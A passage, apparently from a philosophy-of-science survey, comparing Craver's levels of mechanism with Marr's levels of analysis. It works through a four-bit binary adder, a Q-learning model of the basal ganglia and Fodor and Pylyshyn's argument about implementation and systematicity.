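The firing also has to match across the experiments, in kind and in strength. Brushing the head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can make it fire so much that it dies, which no amount of brushing will do, so results from extreme stimulation reveal little about how a brush works. When everything matches, the neuron lies causally between the tap and the retreat, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what it is to be a component. They draw on Harinen's (2014) *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, which argued that an important group of relations between levels is causal after all.

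A part can fail the new test and still be a component. People have two kidneys, and if a surgeon removes one, the other takes over. Craver's earlier paper allows for such backups with an idea from Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*. On this view, a component is a necessary member of some group of parts that together suffice for the activity, even if another group would also suffice. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals, raises a different difficulty. Nobody can ride without it, but pedalling does not change it, and stimulating it cannot make the bicycle go.

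### The argument since 2021

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, accept that the new experiments are possible but think that the reply concedes too much. Mutual manipulability was supposed to identify a non-causal relation between parts and wholes. If a component is just a step between tap and retreat, finding components is ordinary causal discovery. The new test also cannot show that something is *not* a component, because something that fails it might still be one, like the kidney. Craver used the older test to exclude blood flow from the mechanisms of mental tasks, but the new test gives him no grounds to do so.

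They also find the phrase "causally between" unclear. If it only means that some causal path leads from the tap through the neuron to the retreat, one of the two bottom-up experiments is redundant and the matching requirement adds nothing. If it means that the tap's influence passes through the neuron, a neuron can pass the test when this isn't true. Their abstract example can be adapted to three imaginary worms. In a well-fed worm, the neuron is always active, and a tap causes a retreat only if the neuron is active, so silencing it prevents the retreat. In a cold worm, a tap does not affect the neuron, but stimulating the neuron directly causes a retreat. In a hungry worm, a tap activates the neuron, but a different neuron produces the retreat. An experimenter who ran a different experiment on each worm could get all three results with matching activity, although the tap does not work through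 this neuron in any of the worms.

That gap looks repairable, since running all three experiments on worms in the same condition would expose the mistake. The bicycle bracket is a harder problem. Pedalling doesn't affect the bracket, so it is not on a causal path from pedalling to moving. If the bracket counts as a component merely because it has to be in place, so do gravity and the friction of the road. Requiring components to be parts of the bicycle would exclude those, but Craver and colleagues had dropped the parthood condition and counted this as an advantage.

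Laboratory results can be just as hard to classify. GABA-A receptors normally help to quiet a cell. *Cell-autonomous GABAARs are essential for NMDAR-mediated synaptic transmission, LTP, and spatial memory* reports that removing them from CA1 neurons in mice reduced NMDA receptor function, eliminated LTP and impaired spatial memory. These results don't settle whether GABA-A receptors take part in LTP or only keep the NMDA receptors working.

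Baumgartner and Casini turn the original objection into a definition. On their "No De-Coupling" theory, the components of an activity belong to a minimal set of its parts such that anything that changes the activity also changes at least one member of the set. This must hold however many further causes one considers. Both kidneys count as components in regulating the blood, but the bracket is not a component in cycling. The theory distinguishes constitutive relevance from causation and also rules out non-components. However, researchers can never finish checking that a set meets the definition. They can only look for a way to change the activity without changing the supposed components, and become more confident as they keep failing to find one.

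### Is "level" doing any work?

Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, asks instead whether anybody needs levels of mechanism at all. Craver and Bechtel present them as a central idea in the life sciences, but when Eronen searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the phrase "cellular level" appeared in only 572 of about 16,500 articles. This measure is crude because scientists can rely on an idea without using the phrase, and Eronen does not base the argument on it.

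The main argument is about which components share a level. Rods and cones, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, both contain sodium channels. If a component of a component also counts as a component of the whole, a channel in a rod shares a level with an entire cone, as in Darden's puzzle. If only direct components of the same whole share a level, a channel in a rod never shares a level with a channel of the same kind in a cone, because the two are direct components of different cells. Craver's hierarchy for spatial memory then has a separate molecular level for each branch instead of a single one.

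Eronen would replace levels with two plainer ideas, composition and scale. Composition is the relation between a whole and its working parts, and scale is how large or fast things are. A rod can affect a neighbouring nerve cell, and it can also release glutamate, a chemical messenger. Glutamate isn't one of the neighbouring cell's components here, so we can simply call it much smaller than that cell, without placing it at a lower level. Composition often doesn't correspond to scale, since the direct components of a rod's response to light include both a large section of the cell and single sodium ions.

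Craver no longer wants a criterion for being at the same level, so the main argument against such a criterion no longer applies to his view. Eronen replies that if things can only ever be at different levels, "level" is an odd word to use. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word, because Eronen keeps the relation between a mechanism and its working parts, which Craver's criterion defines. But the criticism does undermine the common practice of assigning two things to the same level of a mechanism just because both are molecules or both are neurons.

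### Interactions that cut across the hierarchy

The hierarchy inside a single mechanism can also be less orderly than it is usually drawn. Nerve cells mostly influence one another at synapses, where the sending and receiving cells interact as separate things. But a group of active cells also produces an electric field that can alter a nearby cell's firing. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling and still disagree about how much it matters in a healthy brain. The field depends on the group's joint activity, so each cell in the group is a component in producing it.

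Suppose that the sending cell at a synapse also belongs to a group of cells whose combined field affects the receiving cell. The two cells interact one to one at the synapse, but the sending cell is only part of what acts on the receiving cell through the field. Anyone who assumes that things must share a level to interact will have to put the two cells on the same level for the first interaction and on different levels for the second.

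Craver's criterion avoids the contradiction because it does not say that interacting things share a level. Neither cell is a component in what the other does, so nothing here acts on its own part. The example does rule out a single correct ranking of everything in a mechanism. The case is more awkward if the receiving cell also helps to produce the field, because the group then seems to act on one of its own members. A defender of Craver can reply that the group's activity at one moment affects the cell's firing at the next, and that the later firing is not part of the earlier activity. This reply works only if one can divide the group's continuous activity into successive stages, much as Craver and colleagues divide the worm's retreat.

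## One adding circuit under both schemes, and whether the schemes can be joined

Computers add with circuits that work on binary digits, or bits. For example, a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers can add 5 and 3. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011, with columns for eights, fours, twos and ones.

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the column to the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
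| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ones column, 1 + 1 makes two, which is 10 in binary, so the circuit outputs 0 and carries 1. The twos column contains a 0 and a 1, and the carry brings its total to two, so the circuit again outputs 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the fours column. The eights column receives only the carry, so the answer is 1000, which is 8.

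### The adder under Marr's levels

At the computational level, the circuit adds, but its four output wires can only show the numbers from 0 to 15. If nothing uses the carry out of the last column, the circuit computes the remainder when the sum is divided by 16, so 9 + 8 gives 1 instead of 17. Whether that function suits the task depends on where the circuit is used. It would be a serious fault in a cash register, but it is right for a device that tracks a pointer on a dial with sixteen marks, because a pointer that moves past the last mark returns to the first.

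The algorithmic level covers the binary code and the procedure of working from right to left with a carry. The code matters as much as the procedure. Engineers often use a code in which 1000 stands for −8, so that one circuit can handle negative numbers too. In that code the same inputs still mean 5 and 3, but the same circuit's output means −8 instead of 8. The procedure can also vary. Some adders work out the carries in advance from the digits, so the later columns don't have to wait for the earlier ones.

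At the implementational level, the digits are voltages. In Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir's example, from *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, 0 to 5 volts represents the digit 0 and 5 to 10 volts represents the digit 1. The answer 1000 is then a high voltage on one output wire and low voltages on the other three. All of these descriptions, from the remainder to the voltages, describe the whole four-bit circuit.

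### The adder under levels of mechanism

The four-bit adder contains four one-bit adders in a row, one for each column. Each receives two digits and a carry, and produces a digit of the sum and a new carry. The new carry travels along a wire to the next one-bit adder.

A one-bit adder is made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. An XOR gate and an AND gate with the same two inputs form a half-adder, in which XOR gives the digit of the sum and AND gives the carry. Two half-adders and an OR gate make a one-bit adder. In the twos column above, the first half-adder receives the digits 0 and 1 and produces a sum of 1 and no carry. The second adds that 1 to the incoming carry and produces a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. The OR gate outputs a carry if either half-adder produces one. Each column has five gates,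 so the whole adder has twenty.

A gate consists of transistors, which are switches operated by voltage. The simplest gate, the inverter, usually has two transistors and turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A high input turns on the transistor that connects the output to ground, which pulls the output low. A low input turns on the other transistor, which connects the output to the power supply and pulls it high.

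These parts also pass Craver's tests for components. In a bottom-up experiment, an engineer holds the carry wire from the ones column at a low voltage, and the circuit adds 5 and 3 and gets 0110, which is 6. In a top-down experiment, the engineer changes the numbers and watches the wire, which goes high for 5 + 3 but stays low for 4 + 3. The plastic case around the chip is also part of the device, but it fails both tests.

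| | Levels of analysis (Marr) | Levels of mechanism (Bechtel and Craver) |
|---|---|---|
| What is related | Descriptions of one whole system | The activity of a whole and the activities of its parts |
| By what relation | Realization, or the answering of different questions about the same system | Composition |
| How many levels | Three | As many as the mechanism turns out to have |
| Where they hold | The same three for every information-processing system | Only within one mechanism |
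| Is lower smaller? | No, since the voltages belong to the whole adder | Yes, since a component is smaller than its whole, although a small thing need not be at a lower level |

The schemes are easiest to confuse at the algorithmic level, because the procedure for four-bit addition has four steps and this circuit has four one-bit adders, one for each step. Even so, dividing a procedure into steps is different from dividing a machine into parts. Engineers also build serial adders, which compute the same function with the same code and the same order of steps, but use a single one-bit adder four times. A small memory holds the carry between steps.

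### Marr's questions at any level of mechanism

Marr's questions can also be asked about the adder's parts. An AND gate computes a function, and that function is the right one for the carry in a half-adder because adding two binary digits produces a carry only when both are 1. A common way to compute it is to produce the opposite answer first and then invert it. Six transistors can do this, four for the first step and two for the second. A transistor also has a job, which is to connect two points when the voltage at a third is high enough. It does this by drawing charge into a thin channel of silicon, which then conducts.

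But the answer about the transistor no longer mentions digits. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir quote the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who treats gates as the primitive components of a computer and holds that one can analyze them further as mechanisms but not as computations. Marr's questions apply below the gates only in a wider form. Zednik widens them to ask of any mechanism *what* it does and *why*, *how* it does it, and *where* in it each operation takes place. He adds that asking these questions at several levels of one mechanism may often be useful.

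Oxidative phosphorylation, a biochemical case that Bechtel has used in discussing levels, illustrates the wider form. In this process, mitochondria, small bodies inside cells, use energy from food to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. The cell needs ATP because its machinery cannot burn sugar directly. Electrons pass along a chain of proteins that pump protons across a membrane, and the returning protons drive the production of ATP. All of this happens in and around the mitochondrion's inner membrane. The same questions apply to ATP synthase, the protein through which the protons return. It uses the flow of protons to make ATP. The flow spins one part of the protein, which changes the shape of the sites where ATP forms. A mitochondrion has no code, so Marr's question about representation has no answer here, but the others have good answers at both levels.

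In a post called *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, Piccinini accuses Marr of missing all this. He calls the mistake "two-levelism", the philosopher William Lycan's term for the view that explanations of the mind come in just two levels, one cognitive and one neural. Piccinini argues that adding a computational level does not help. Brains contain systems made of areas, which are made of networks, which are made of neurons, and at each level one can ask what something does and how it is implemented. Computers have similar levels, from processors down to logic gates.

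Lycan's picture explains why the charge is appealing. *Lycan Levels* describes a hierarchy in which one can explain an item at any level either by its purpose or by its parts, which are one level down. "Function" and "structure" are therefore relative terms. A gate, for example, is part of an adder's structure and also the function that some transistors perform. Dividing a brain just once, with all the functions above the line and all the structure below it, overlooks the levels on either side.

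Marr probably didn't make this mistake. In a comment on the post, Basileios Kroustallis points out that Marr was willing to distinguish lower and higher stages within the neural explanation, from single neurons to whole areas. On Kroustallis's reading, Marr insisted only that a separate computational explanation is essential, however complete the neural one becomes. The four levels that Marr and Poggio listed in 1976 support this, because they put components such as adders above the hardware that makes them up. The charge is fairer against readers of Marr who treat "the algorithm" and "the neurons" as two levels, one above the other, and then argue over which theory belongs at which level.

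Piccinini has another objection, which holds despite this defence. Not every procedure can run on every machine, so to know which procedure a system follows, we have to know something about its parts. For instance, an engineer who sees only the inputs and outputs of a four-bit adder cannot tell whether it contains four one-bit adders or only one.

### A voltage is not part of a digit

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir argue that the two schemes don't fit together easily, even if Marr's questions apply at every level of mechanism. An adder, its gates and their transistors look like a single hierarchy of wholes and parts, but the subject of the explanation changes on the way down. The explanation of the adder by its gates is about digits, while the explanation of a gate by its transistors is about voltages.

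Suppose a gate outputs a 1 and its output wire is at 7 volts. The 7 volts is the physical state that counts as the digit 1 in this circuit. It is not part of the digit in the way that a transistor is part of the gate. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir describe this relation as a mapping, which assigns a range of voltages to each digit so that changes in the voltages follow the rules for the digits. A mapping does not connect a whole to its parts, but mechanistic explanation is supposed to proceed from wholes to parts at every step.

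The problem also arises above the gates. A one-bit adder has gates as its computational parts, and it also works with voltages. Both the gates and the voltages seem to be "below" the adder, but in different senses, and it is unclear how they are related.

Some of the puzzle goes away if "gate" means a particular device on a chip. Transistors are parts of that device in the ordinary sense, and they explain why its output is at 7 volts. But to conclude that its output is 1, we also need to know which voltages represent which digits, and no part of the gate provides that information. The explanation needs this mapping, so the remaining question is where the mapping belongs in it.

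### One hierarchy or two

One solution uses a single hierarchy, in which each step down leads from a whole to its parts, and puts digits and voltages together at every level down to the gates. The top level contains the addition of four-bit numbers and the voltages on the adder's wires. The next contains the four one-bit adders, with their digits and voltages, and so on. Below the gates, only physical properties remain.

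This solution has a problem whether or not the digits add anything to the voltages. If they only describe the voltages in less detail, a full account of the voltages makes them redundant. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir object that scientists treat computational explanations as more than a summary of the physical details. If the digits add something, such as a connection to the purchases that a cash register totals, each level contains two kinds of property, and how the two are related is as unclear as before.

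The other solution keeps two separate hierarchies. The computational one runs from the adder down to its gates, and the physical one runs from the whole circuit through its transistors to the silicon. Mappings connect the two, and the same computational hierarchy can map onto many physical ones, including that of an adder made of vacuum tubes. The two still constrain each other, because the computation determines which physical details matter and the physical system has to be capable of the computation. The drawback is that one capacity now has two explanations in terms of parts, so supporters have to say which one explains the adding. They usually answer that the computational one does, and that the physical one explains how the computation is carried out.

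The levels in the two schemes need not match one to one. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. With the right starting pattern, blocks of 2,048 by 2,048 cells behave like single giant cells that follow the same rule, although each giant step takes 35,328 ordinary ones. Blocks of these blocks can behave like still larger cells in the same way. The same computation therefore occurs at successive levels of mechanism rather than at any single one.

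Fuentes thinks the choice between one hierarchy and two is a false dilemma. The philosopher Kuokkanen had defended a single hierarchy, in which a computational description is a physical description with the details of the material left out. Fuentes agrees that leaving out details is all it takes to get from the physical description to the computational one, but the step can't be reversed. One can work out the diagram of the gates from a diagram of the electronics, but not the electronics from the gates, because the device might contain transistors or vacuum tubes. The computational hierarchy covers more systems than any one physical hierarchy does, so the two are not identical, but they are not fully separate either, because a physical computation is always the computation of some actual or possible device.

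This is sensible, but it makes the step from electronics to gates look easier than it is. Take a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high. If high counts as 1, it is an AND gate. If high counts as 0, its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it an OR gate. The electronics do not settle which reading is right. A one-bit adder remains a one-bit adder when every 1 and 0 in it is swapped, even though its AND gates become OR gates. Someone could therefore know every voltage in the circuit, and even that it adds, without knowing which gates it contains. To find the computation, somebody has to choose a code as well as leave out details. Shagrir draws a stronger conclusion from such considerations, that what the states represent helps determine which computation a system performs. Fuentes and Piccinini reject this conclusion.

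### A test case: learning from rewards

Engineers designed the adder to have tidy levels, so it might be a poor guide to brains. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir therefore test both solutions on reinforcement learning, in which a person or animal learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In the standard experiment, the subject chooses repeatedly among options that, like slot machines, give rewards of different sizes at different rates.

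In a simple and widely used model, called Q-learning, the learner keeps a value for each action, which estimates the reward to expect from it. After each choice, the learner compares the reward *R* with the value *V* of the chosen action. The difference, *R* − *V*, is the reward prediction error. The learner then moves the value part of the way towards the reward:

new *V* = *V* + α(*R* − *V*)

The learning rate α determines how far the value moves. Suppose an action has a value of 0.5 and yields a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value rises by a tenth of that, 0.05, to 0.55. If the same action yields no reward next time, the error is −0.55 and the value falls to 0.495. The values of the other actions do not change.

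A learner who always chose the action with the highest value might never retry one that had given poor results at first by chance. Q-learning models therefore often use a rule called softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to *e*^(β*V*), where *V* is the action's value, *e* is about 2.718, and β determines how strongly the learner favours higher values. With two actions valued at 0.55 and 0.5, the learner picks the better one about 51 percent of the time if β is 1, and about 62 percent of the time if β is 10.

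This gives a computational hierarchy. Learning divides into choosing actions and updating values, and updating divides into computing the prediction error, scaling it by the learning rate and adding the result to the old value. These steps can be described without referring to a brain, and a computer can do all of them. Neuroscientists have also proposed a physical hierarchy in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In one model, cells in the striatum represent the values of actions and send signals to the pallidum, which selects an action. Dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain signal the prediction error to the striatum.

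Research practice gives some support to the idea of two hierarchies. Scientists have looked for the brain's version of the learning rate without first establishing where the brain computes the value that depends on it. People who take a mechanism apart usually identify the whole before looking for its parts, but people who match two separate hierarchies can start anywhere. Mathematicians studying Q-learning and anatomists studying the basal ganglia have also worked without considering each other's subject.

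Other evidence favours a single hierarchy. Some rivals to Q-learning adjust the probability of each action directly, without using values. A 2005 report that cells in the striatum represented the values of particular actions counted in favour of Q-learning over those rivals. (In 2018, Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein reopened the question of whether such cells exist.) If physical findings decide between computational models, perhaps nobody regards such a model as an explanation until somebody has found it in the brain. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir conclude that the case is compatible with both pictures.

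Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir are firmer in claiming that the computational model is more than an incomplete description of the causes. They point to a 2012 experiment in which stimulating certain cells in the striatum biased the subjects' choices. The researchers reported this effect and also concluded that the stimulation mimicked a change in an action's value. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir argue that if the model were only an incomplete description of the causes, it would have had nothing to add once the experiment had revealed them directly.

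How scientists talk is weak evidence by itself, but the computational reading also predicts that the same increase in an action's value will have less effect on choice when that action is already well ahead. Under the softmax rule with β at 10, raising one action's value by 0.05 raises the probability of choosing it from 50 to 62 percent when the two values start out equal, but only from 99.3 to 99.6 percent when that action is already ahead by 0.5. "Stimulation biases choice" does not imply this difference.

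### Are functional explanations only sketches?

A disagreement about psychology underlies the choice of hierarchy. Psychologists often explain an ability by functional analysis, which divides it into simpler abilities that together produce it. For example, the six ACT-R rules for column addition describe what the student does at each step but don't describe nerve cells.

Piccinini and Craver hold that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism that leaves out some of its structure. Once researchers fill in what is missing, the analysis becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology is not distinct and autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

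The best argument for this view is that something has to perform the steps. An analysis that mentions only the steps of binary addition, such as putting down a digit and carrying, doesn't specify what performs them. Those steps fit the four-part adder and the serial adder equally well. Learning which adder is in the box adds structural detail to the explanation of how the device adds, but doesn't seem to turn it into a different kind of explanation.

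Critics often reply that if functional analyses are sketches, more detail must always make them better, and a good psychological model would then be a poor explanation. Fuentes thinks this misunderstands what a sketch is, and cites a condition developed by the philosopher David Kaplan. Under this condition, a model explains something to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities and organization in the actual mechanism, and the relations among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. The details in the model must be right, but the model doesn't have to include every detail. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, likewise separates two scales that Craver uses, one from sketches to complete models and the other from how a system might work to how it actually works. For example, a full wiring diagram of a serial adder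 is complete, but it doesn't correctly describe an adder with four one-bit adders.

Another objection, raised in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, is that Piccinini and Craver claim that functional analyses *are* mechanism sketches but support this by arguing about what functional analyses *should* be. A psychologist could agree that it would be good to know the parts and still deny that a theory of the steps describes those parts.

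Weiskopf goes further and argues that some psychological models explain well without being mechanistic at all. One example is a 1992 model of object recognition by John Hummel and Irving Biederman. The model keeps track of which features belong to the same part of an object by making the units for those features fire together. The links that synchronize these units work at infinite speed, which nothing in a brain could do. The links therefore do not correspond to any component, yet Weiskopf sees no sign that the modellers meant to replace them with something more realistic. *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* places mechanistic explanation within a wider class of causal explanations that divide a system into components. On this view, a model can describe real causes without describing a mechanism.

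Zednik answers that the instant links make the model easier to understand, which does not necessarily make it a better explanation. They let the modellers isolate what synchronized firing contributes. But a model that contains them is unlikely to predict exact reaction times, so researchers who want such detail will have to replace them. Similarly, modellers who care about brains have looked for more realistic substitutes for the standard training procedure for connectionist networks, which requires signals to travel backwards across synapses. This fairly describes how such models tend to develop, but it does not show that the earlier version explained nothing.

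The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro defends autonomy with an experiment that Saul Sternberg reported in the 1960s. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) examines the experiment in detail. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, then saw a test number and indicated whether it had been on the list. If they searched their memory one item at a time and stopped at a match, "yes" answers should have been faster. For a list of four, finding a match would take 2.5 comparisons on average, while ruling one out would take all four. But the response times were equal. Sternberg concluded that participants check the whole list every time, even after they have found the number. This explains why the times are equal, and the explanation doesn't seem to be missing any facts about neurons.

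Rumana concedes the point for questions of the form "why this rather than that?" and for explanations of general kinds of behaviour. But Rumana holds that the sketch argument still works when the aim is to explain everything about one person's response on one occasion, because every factor that made a difference then matters, and some of those factors are physical parts. This saves the argument only for a kind of explanation that psychologists seldom seek. Sternberg, for example, did not want to know everything about a single press of a lever.

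Rumana also suggests a better defence of autonomy, based on the task. Sternberg's instructions made some responses correct and others incorrect. Functional analysis explains how people manage to respond correctly, so it has to refer to what makes a response correct. If what makes it correct is independent of anything inside the participant, functional analysis includes something that no description of a mechanism contains. If the task is only whatever the mechanism does or evolved to do, the sketch view is correct. Rumana favours independent tasks but doesn't claim to have proved that they exist. The cash register makes the idea plausible, because the rules of fair shopping would be the same whatever was inside the machine. The idea is also close to Marr's question of why a system computes one function and not another.

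### Combining the schemes

Even if the sketch view is right, Marr's levels might still be worth keeping as the three perspectives that Bechtel and Shagrir describe. Their point about patterns that a list of components would not reveal applies to adders as well as to cells. In the four-part adder, each column has to wait for a carry from the one before, so in the worst case the time an addition takes grows in proportion to the number of columns, whether the adder is made of transistors, vacuum tubes or wooden levers. An engineer who knew only the properties of one chip could calculate its delay but might not notice that the pattern of carrying was responsible. Researchers can also use one perspective to guide another, since they can use the procedure to work out which parts to look for.

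Zednik asks why anyone should have to answer "how?" twice. If a chip's physical properties already produce the delay, the abstract pattern they realize produces nothing further. This objection assumes that an explanation has to cite an extra cause. Bechtel and Shagrir can reply that the pattern adds information about which physical facts make no difference. Faster transistors shorten the wait at each column, but the total delay still grows with the number of columns.

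Zednik proposes that we stop treating the algorithmic level as more abstract than the implementational one. The algorithmic level covers a mechanism's operations, and the implementational level covers the parts that perform them. This distinction fits the two adders well, which perform the same operations in different places. It also explains why Zednik denies that cognitive models are autonomous, since researchers often discover an operation by first finding the part that performs it. The proposal is less useful for relating digits to voltages. One can locate the carry operation in a certain wire and still need a code to interpret the wire's voltage as a 1.

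In *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, van Bree (2023) instead treats the computation as what needs explaining, and the mechanism that explains it as an algorithm together with the physical parts that realize it. On this view, neither a list of neurons and synapses nor an algorithm that nobody has connected to physical parts is a mechanism of cognition. Computer memory qualifies because its algorithm stores binary symbols at addresses where the machine can read or change them, and transistors that switch on and off realize the symbols. Van Bree's test of understanding is whether one can interfere with the parts to change the output on purpose. The engineer who holds one carry wire at 0 and correctly predicts that 5 + 3 will come out as 6 has passed this test, and needed to know both the procedure and the wiring to do so. According to van Bree, much research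 on the brain does not get this far because it finds where and when a process happens but not how.

One difficulty with this arrangement is that it leaves the computational level with nothing to explain, although Bechtel and Shagrir use that level to explain why a system computes one function and not another. Another is that what needs explaining changes from level to level. The AND function is part of the mechanism that explains how the adder works, but it needs explaining itself when the question is how a gate works.

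The philosopher Jens Harbecke deals with this by building the change into his standard for a good explanation. He proposes that a model of a cognitive system explains well to the extent that it connects several levels of mechanism and shows that at least several of them carry out computations. The relevant parts of each computation must map onto distinguishable things and activities in the mechanism. This excludes programs that nobody has located in a mechanism and wiring diagrams that nobody can interpret. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir note that the proposal resembles their single mixed hierarchy, and their question about how the computational and physical properties at each level are related applies to it too. The standard is also demanding enough that Sternberg's account of memory search would rate poorly, because it covers only one level and locates nothing in a mechanism, even though it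 answers the question Sternberg asked.

The adder meets Harbecke's standard easily, because engineers can point to the wire for each carry and the transistors for each gate. The model of learning from rewards meets it only in part, because neuroscientists have good candidates for the cells that signal prediction errors but disagree about whether they have found cells that represent the values of actions.

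## What Fodor and Pylyshyn mean by implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn used "implement" in two ways when they argued that neural networks might merely implement a classical architecture. The word can describe how a voltage relates to the digit it counts as, or how logic gates relate to the adder that contains them. Fodor and Pylyshyn also used several ideas of what a level is, and their argument depends on only some of them.

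### Levels by size and levels by content

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss levels early because connectionists were already arguing about them (Broadbent had debated levels with Rumelhart and McClelland in 1985). They describe a series of levels from quarks to galaxies to show that a scientist's account of causes at one size may differ greatly from the account at the next. But size doesn't help anyone choose the level for a theory of the mind, since a pebble can be as big as a mouse's brain and still not think.

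Fodor and Pylyshyn identify the cognitive level by content rather than size. On their criterion, a level is cognitive if and only if its states represent things in the world. The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a river isn't a cognitive system because it can't satisfy a large range of goals under a large range of conditions. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a river that "wants" to reach the sea first "wants" to get halfway there, then half the remaining distance, and so on, and so has a great many goals. The real difference is that states representing goals help cause people's behavior but not a river's movement.

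On this view, the architecture of the mind is what a user's manual for it would list, namely the basic operations and resources for handling representations. Suppose neuroscientists found that nerve cells form a connectionist network, but that the states of single cells represent nothing. This would not settle whether the mind's architecture is classical or connectionist, because such a network could implement either.

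But most connectionist models assign content to their units. In Feldman and Ballard's model of the Necker cube, each unit stands for a feature of the cube seen in one of its two orientations. Units for the same orientation excite each other and units for rival features inhibit each other, so the network settles into one of two stable states. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion, this is a theory at the cognitive level. They think most connectionist models are too, so connectionists who want to offer theories of implementation would have to describe their networks differently.

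### Structure within a level

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B", written A&B. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The symbol "A" is part of the symbol "A&B". In the connectionist machine, one node means A&B, another means A, and excitation passes from the first to the second. A node is whatever has content, whether a single unit or a group of units. The A&B node doesn't contain the A node, even though its label on a diagram contains the letter A. Changing the labels wouldn't change how the machine runs.

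Spreading a node over many units doesn't by itself give it constituent structure. "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary" because both represent something, so constituency is a relation within the cognitive level. A node's units don't represent anything, although the node does, so their relation to it is one between levels.

Even when the units have content of their own, the set of active units may not determine which thought the network represents. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves Mary with three active units, for John as the one who acts, for loving, and for Mary as the one acted on. To add that Bill hates Sally, it turns on three more. The same six units would be active for the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because nothing records who loves or hates whom. A designer could add a unit for "the one who loves Mary", another for "the one who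 hates Sally" and so on, but the network would then need about as many units as a language has sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn say that units realize a node. The joint activity of the whole group does realize the node, but a single unit is only a part of the group, like a spark plug in an engine.

### From expressions to brain states

If the brain contains structured expressions, something physical has to correspond to their structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a mapping, F, from expressions to brain states. It assigns a physical state to each simple symbol and builds up the rest with rules such as:

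F[P&Q] = B(F[P], F[Q])

Here F[P] is the state that encodes P, and B is a physical relation between the states that encode the two parts. For (A&B)&C, the rule applies twice. The relation first holds between the states for A and B, and then between the resulting state and the state for C. The relation has to be the same both times, or at least work in the same way.

A computer could represent a conjunction with a memory cell that holds the addresses of its two conjuncts. For (A&B)&C, one cell would point to A and B, and a second would point to the first cell and to C. To infer P from P&Q, the machine follows the first address. The same step takes it from A&B to A and from (A&B)&C to A&B, so it doesn't need a separate instruction for each case.

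Fodor and Pylyshyn add that these physical relations must cause the system's behaviour. A way of pairing brain states with expressions wouldn't be enough if something else in the brain caused the behaviour.

This mapping covers the relations between symbols as well as the symbols themselves, so it requires more than the mapping that assigns voltages to digits in an adder. The brain state has the structure of (A&B)&C because its elements are physically related in the right way, which makes this a case of realization. But Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a simple symbol may take up as much space as a complex symbol that contains it, and that a computer can scatter neighbouring symbols across its memory. Constituents therefore need not be components in Craver's sense, which have to be smaller than the whole and located within it.

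### Rivers and a VAX

Later in the paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that nobody expects the theory of protons to look much like the theory of rocks and rivers, even though rocks and rivers are "implemented in" protons. Implementation here is composition, because a proton is part of a river. The Roman poet Lucretius made the mistake they warn against when he supposed that hooks and eyes hold atoms together, as they can hold larger things together.

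Fodor and Pylyshyn rely more on a comparison with the VAX, a conventional computer made by DEC. Most programs on a VAX carry out one step at a time, but each time the machine accesses its memory, it sends pulses through a large fraction of its registers. Its hardware is therefore "massively parallel", a phrase connectionists used for the brain. Their rule of thumb for telling whether a claim is about the mind's architecture or its implementation is to ask whether the same claim is true of a VAX at its implementation level. A VAX is also a network of elements that pass on excitation and change state at something like a threshold, but it still processes representations as a conventional computer does.

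In the VAX example, the program and the electrical activity belong to the same whole machine, so the relation is realization. The river and VAX examples both show that a higher level need not resemble the one below. But the VAX example shows only that parallel hardware *can* run a step-by-step program. To argue that the brain implements a classical architecture, Fodor and Pylyshyn need evidence about thought.

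### The argument in four premises

That evidence is systematicity, the fact that being able to think one thought goes with being able to think certain others. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book, where one can memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Somebody who memorized sums one by one might likewise know 36 + 23 but not 23 + 36, whereas a student who knows the single-digit sums and the six ACT-R rules can do both. Queloz points out in *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) that "systematic" can also mean that a body of thought is consistent, coherent and comprehensive, but the 1988 argument doesn't depend on that broader sense.

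The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A theory of cognitive architecture is about an organism's representational states and the processes that operate on them.
2. Thought is systematic, and only representations with constituents, together with processes that respond to those constituents, can explain why.
3. A network that has such representations and processes realizes a classical architecture, and a network that lacks them fails to explain systematic thought.
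4. What only realizes an architecture is no part of the theory of that architecture.

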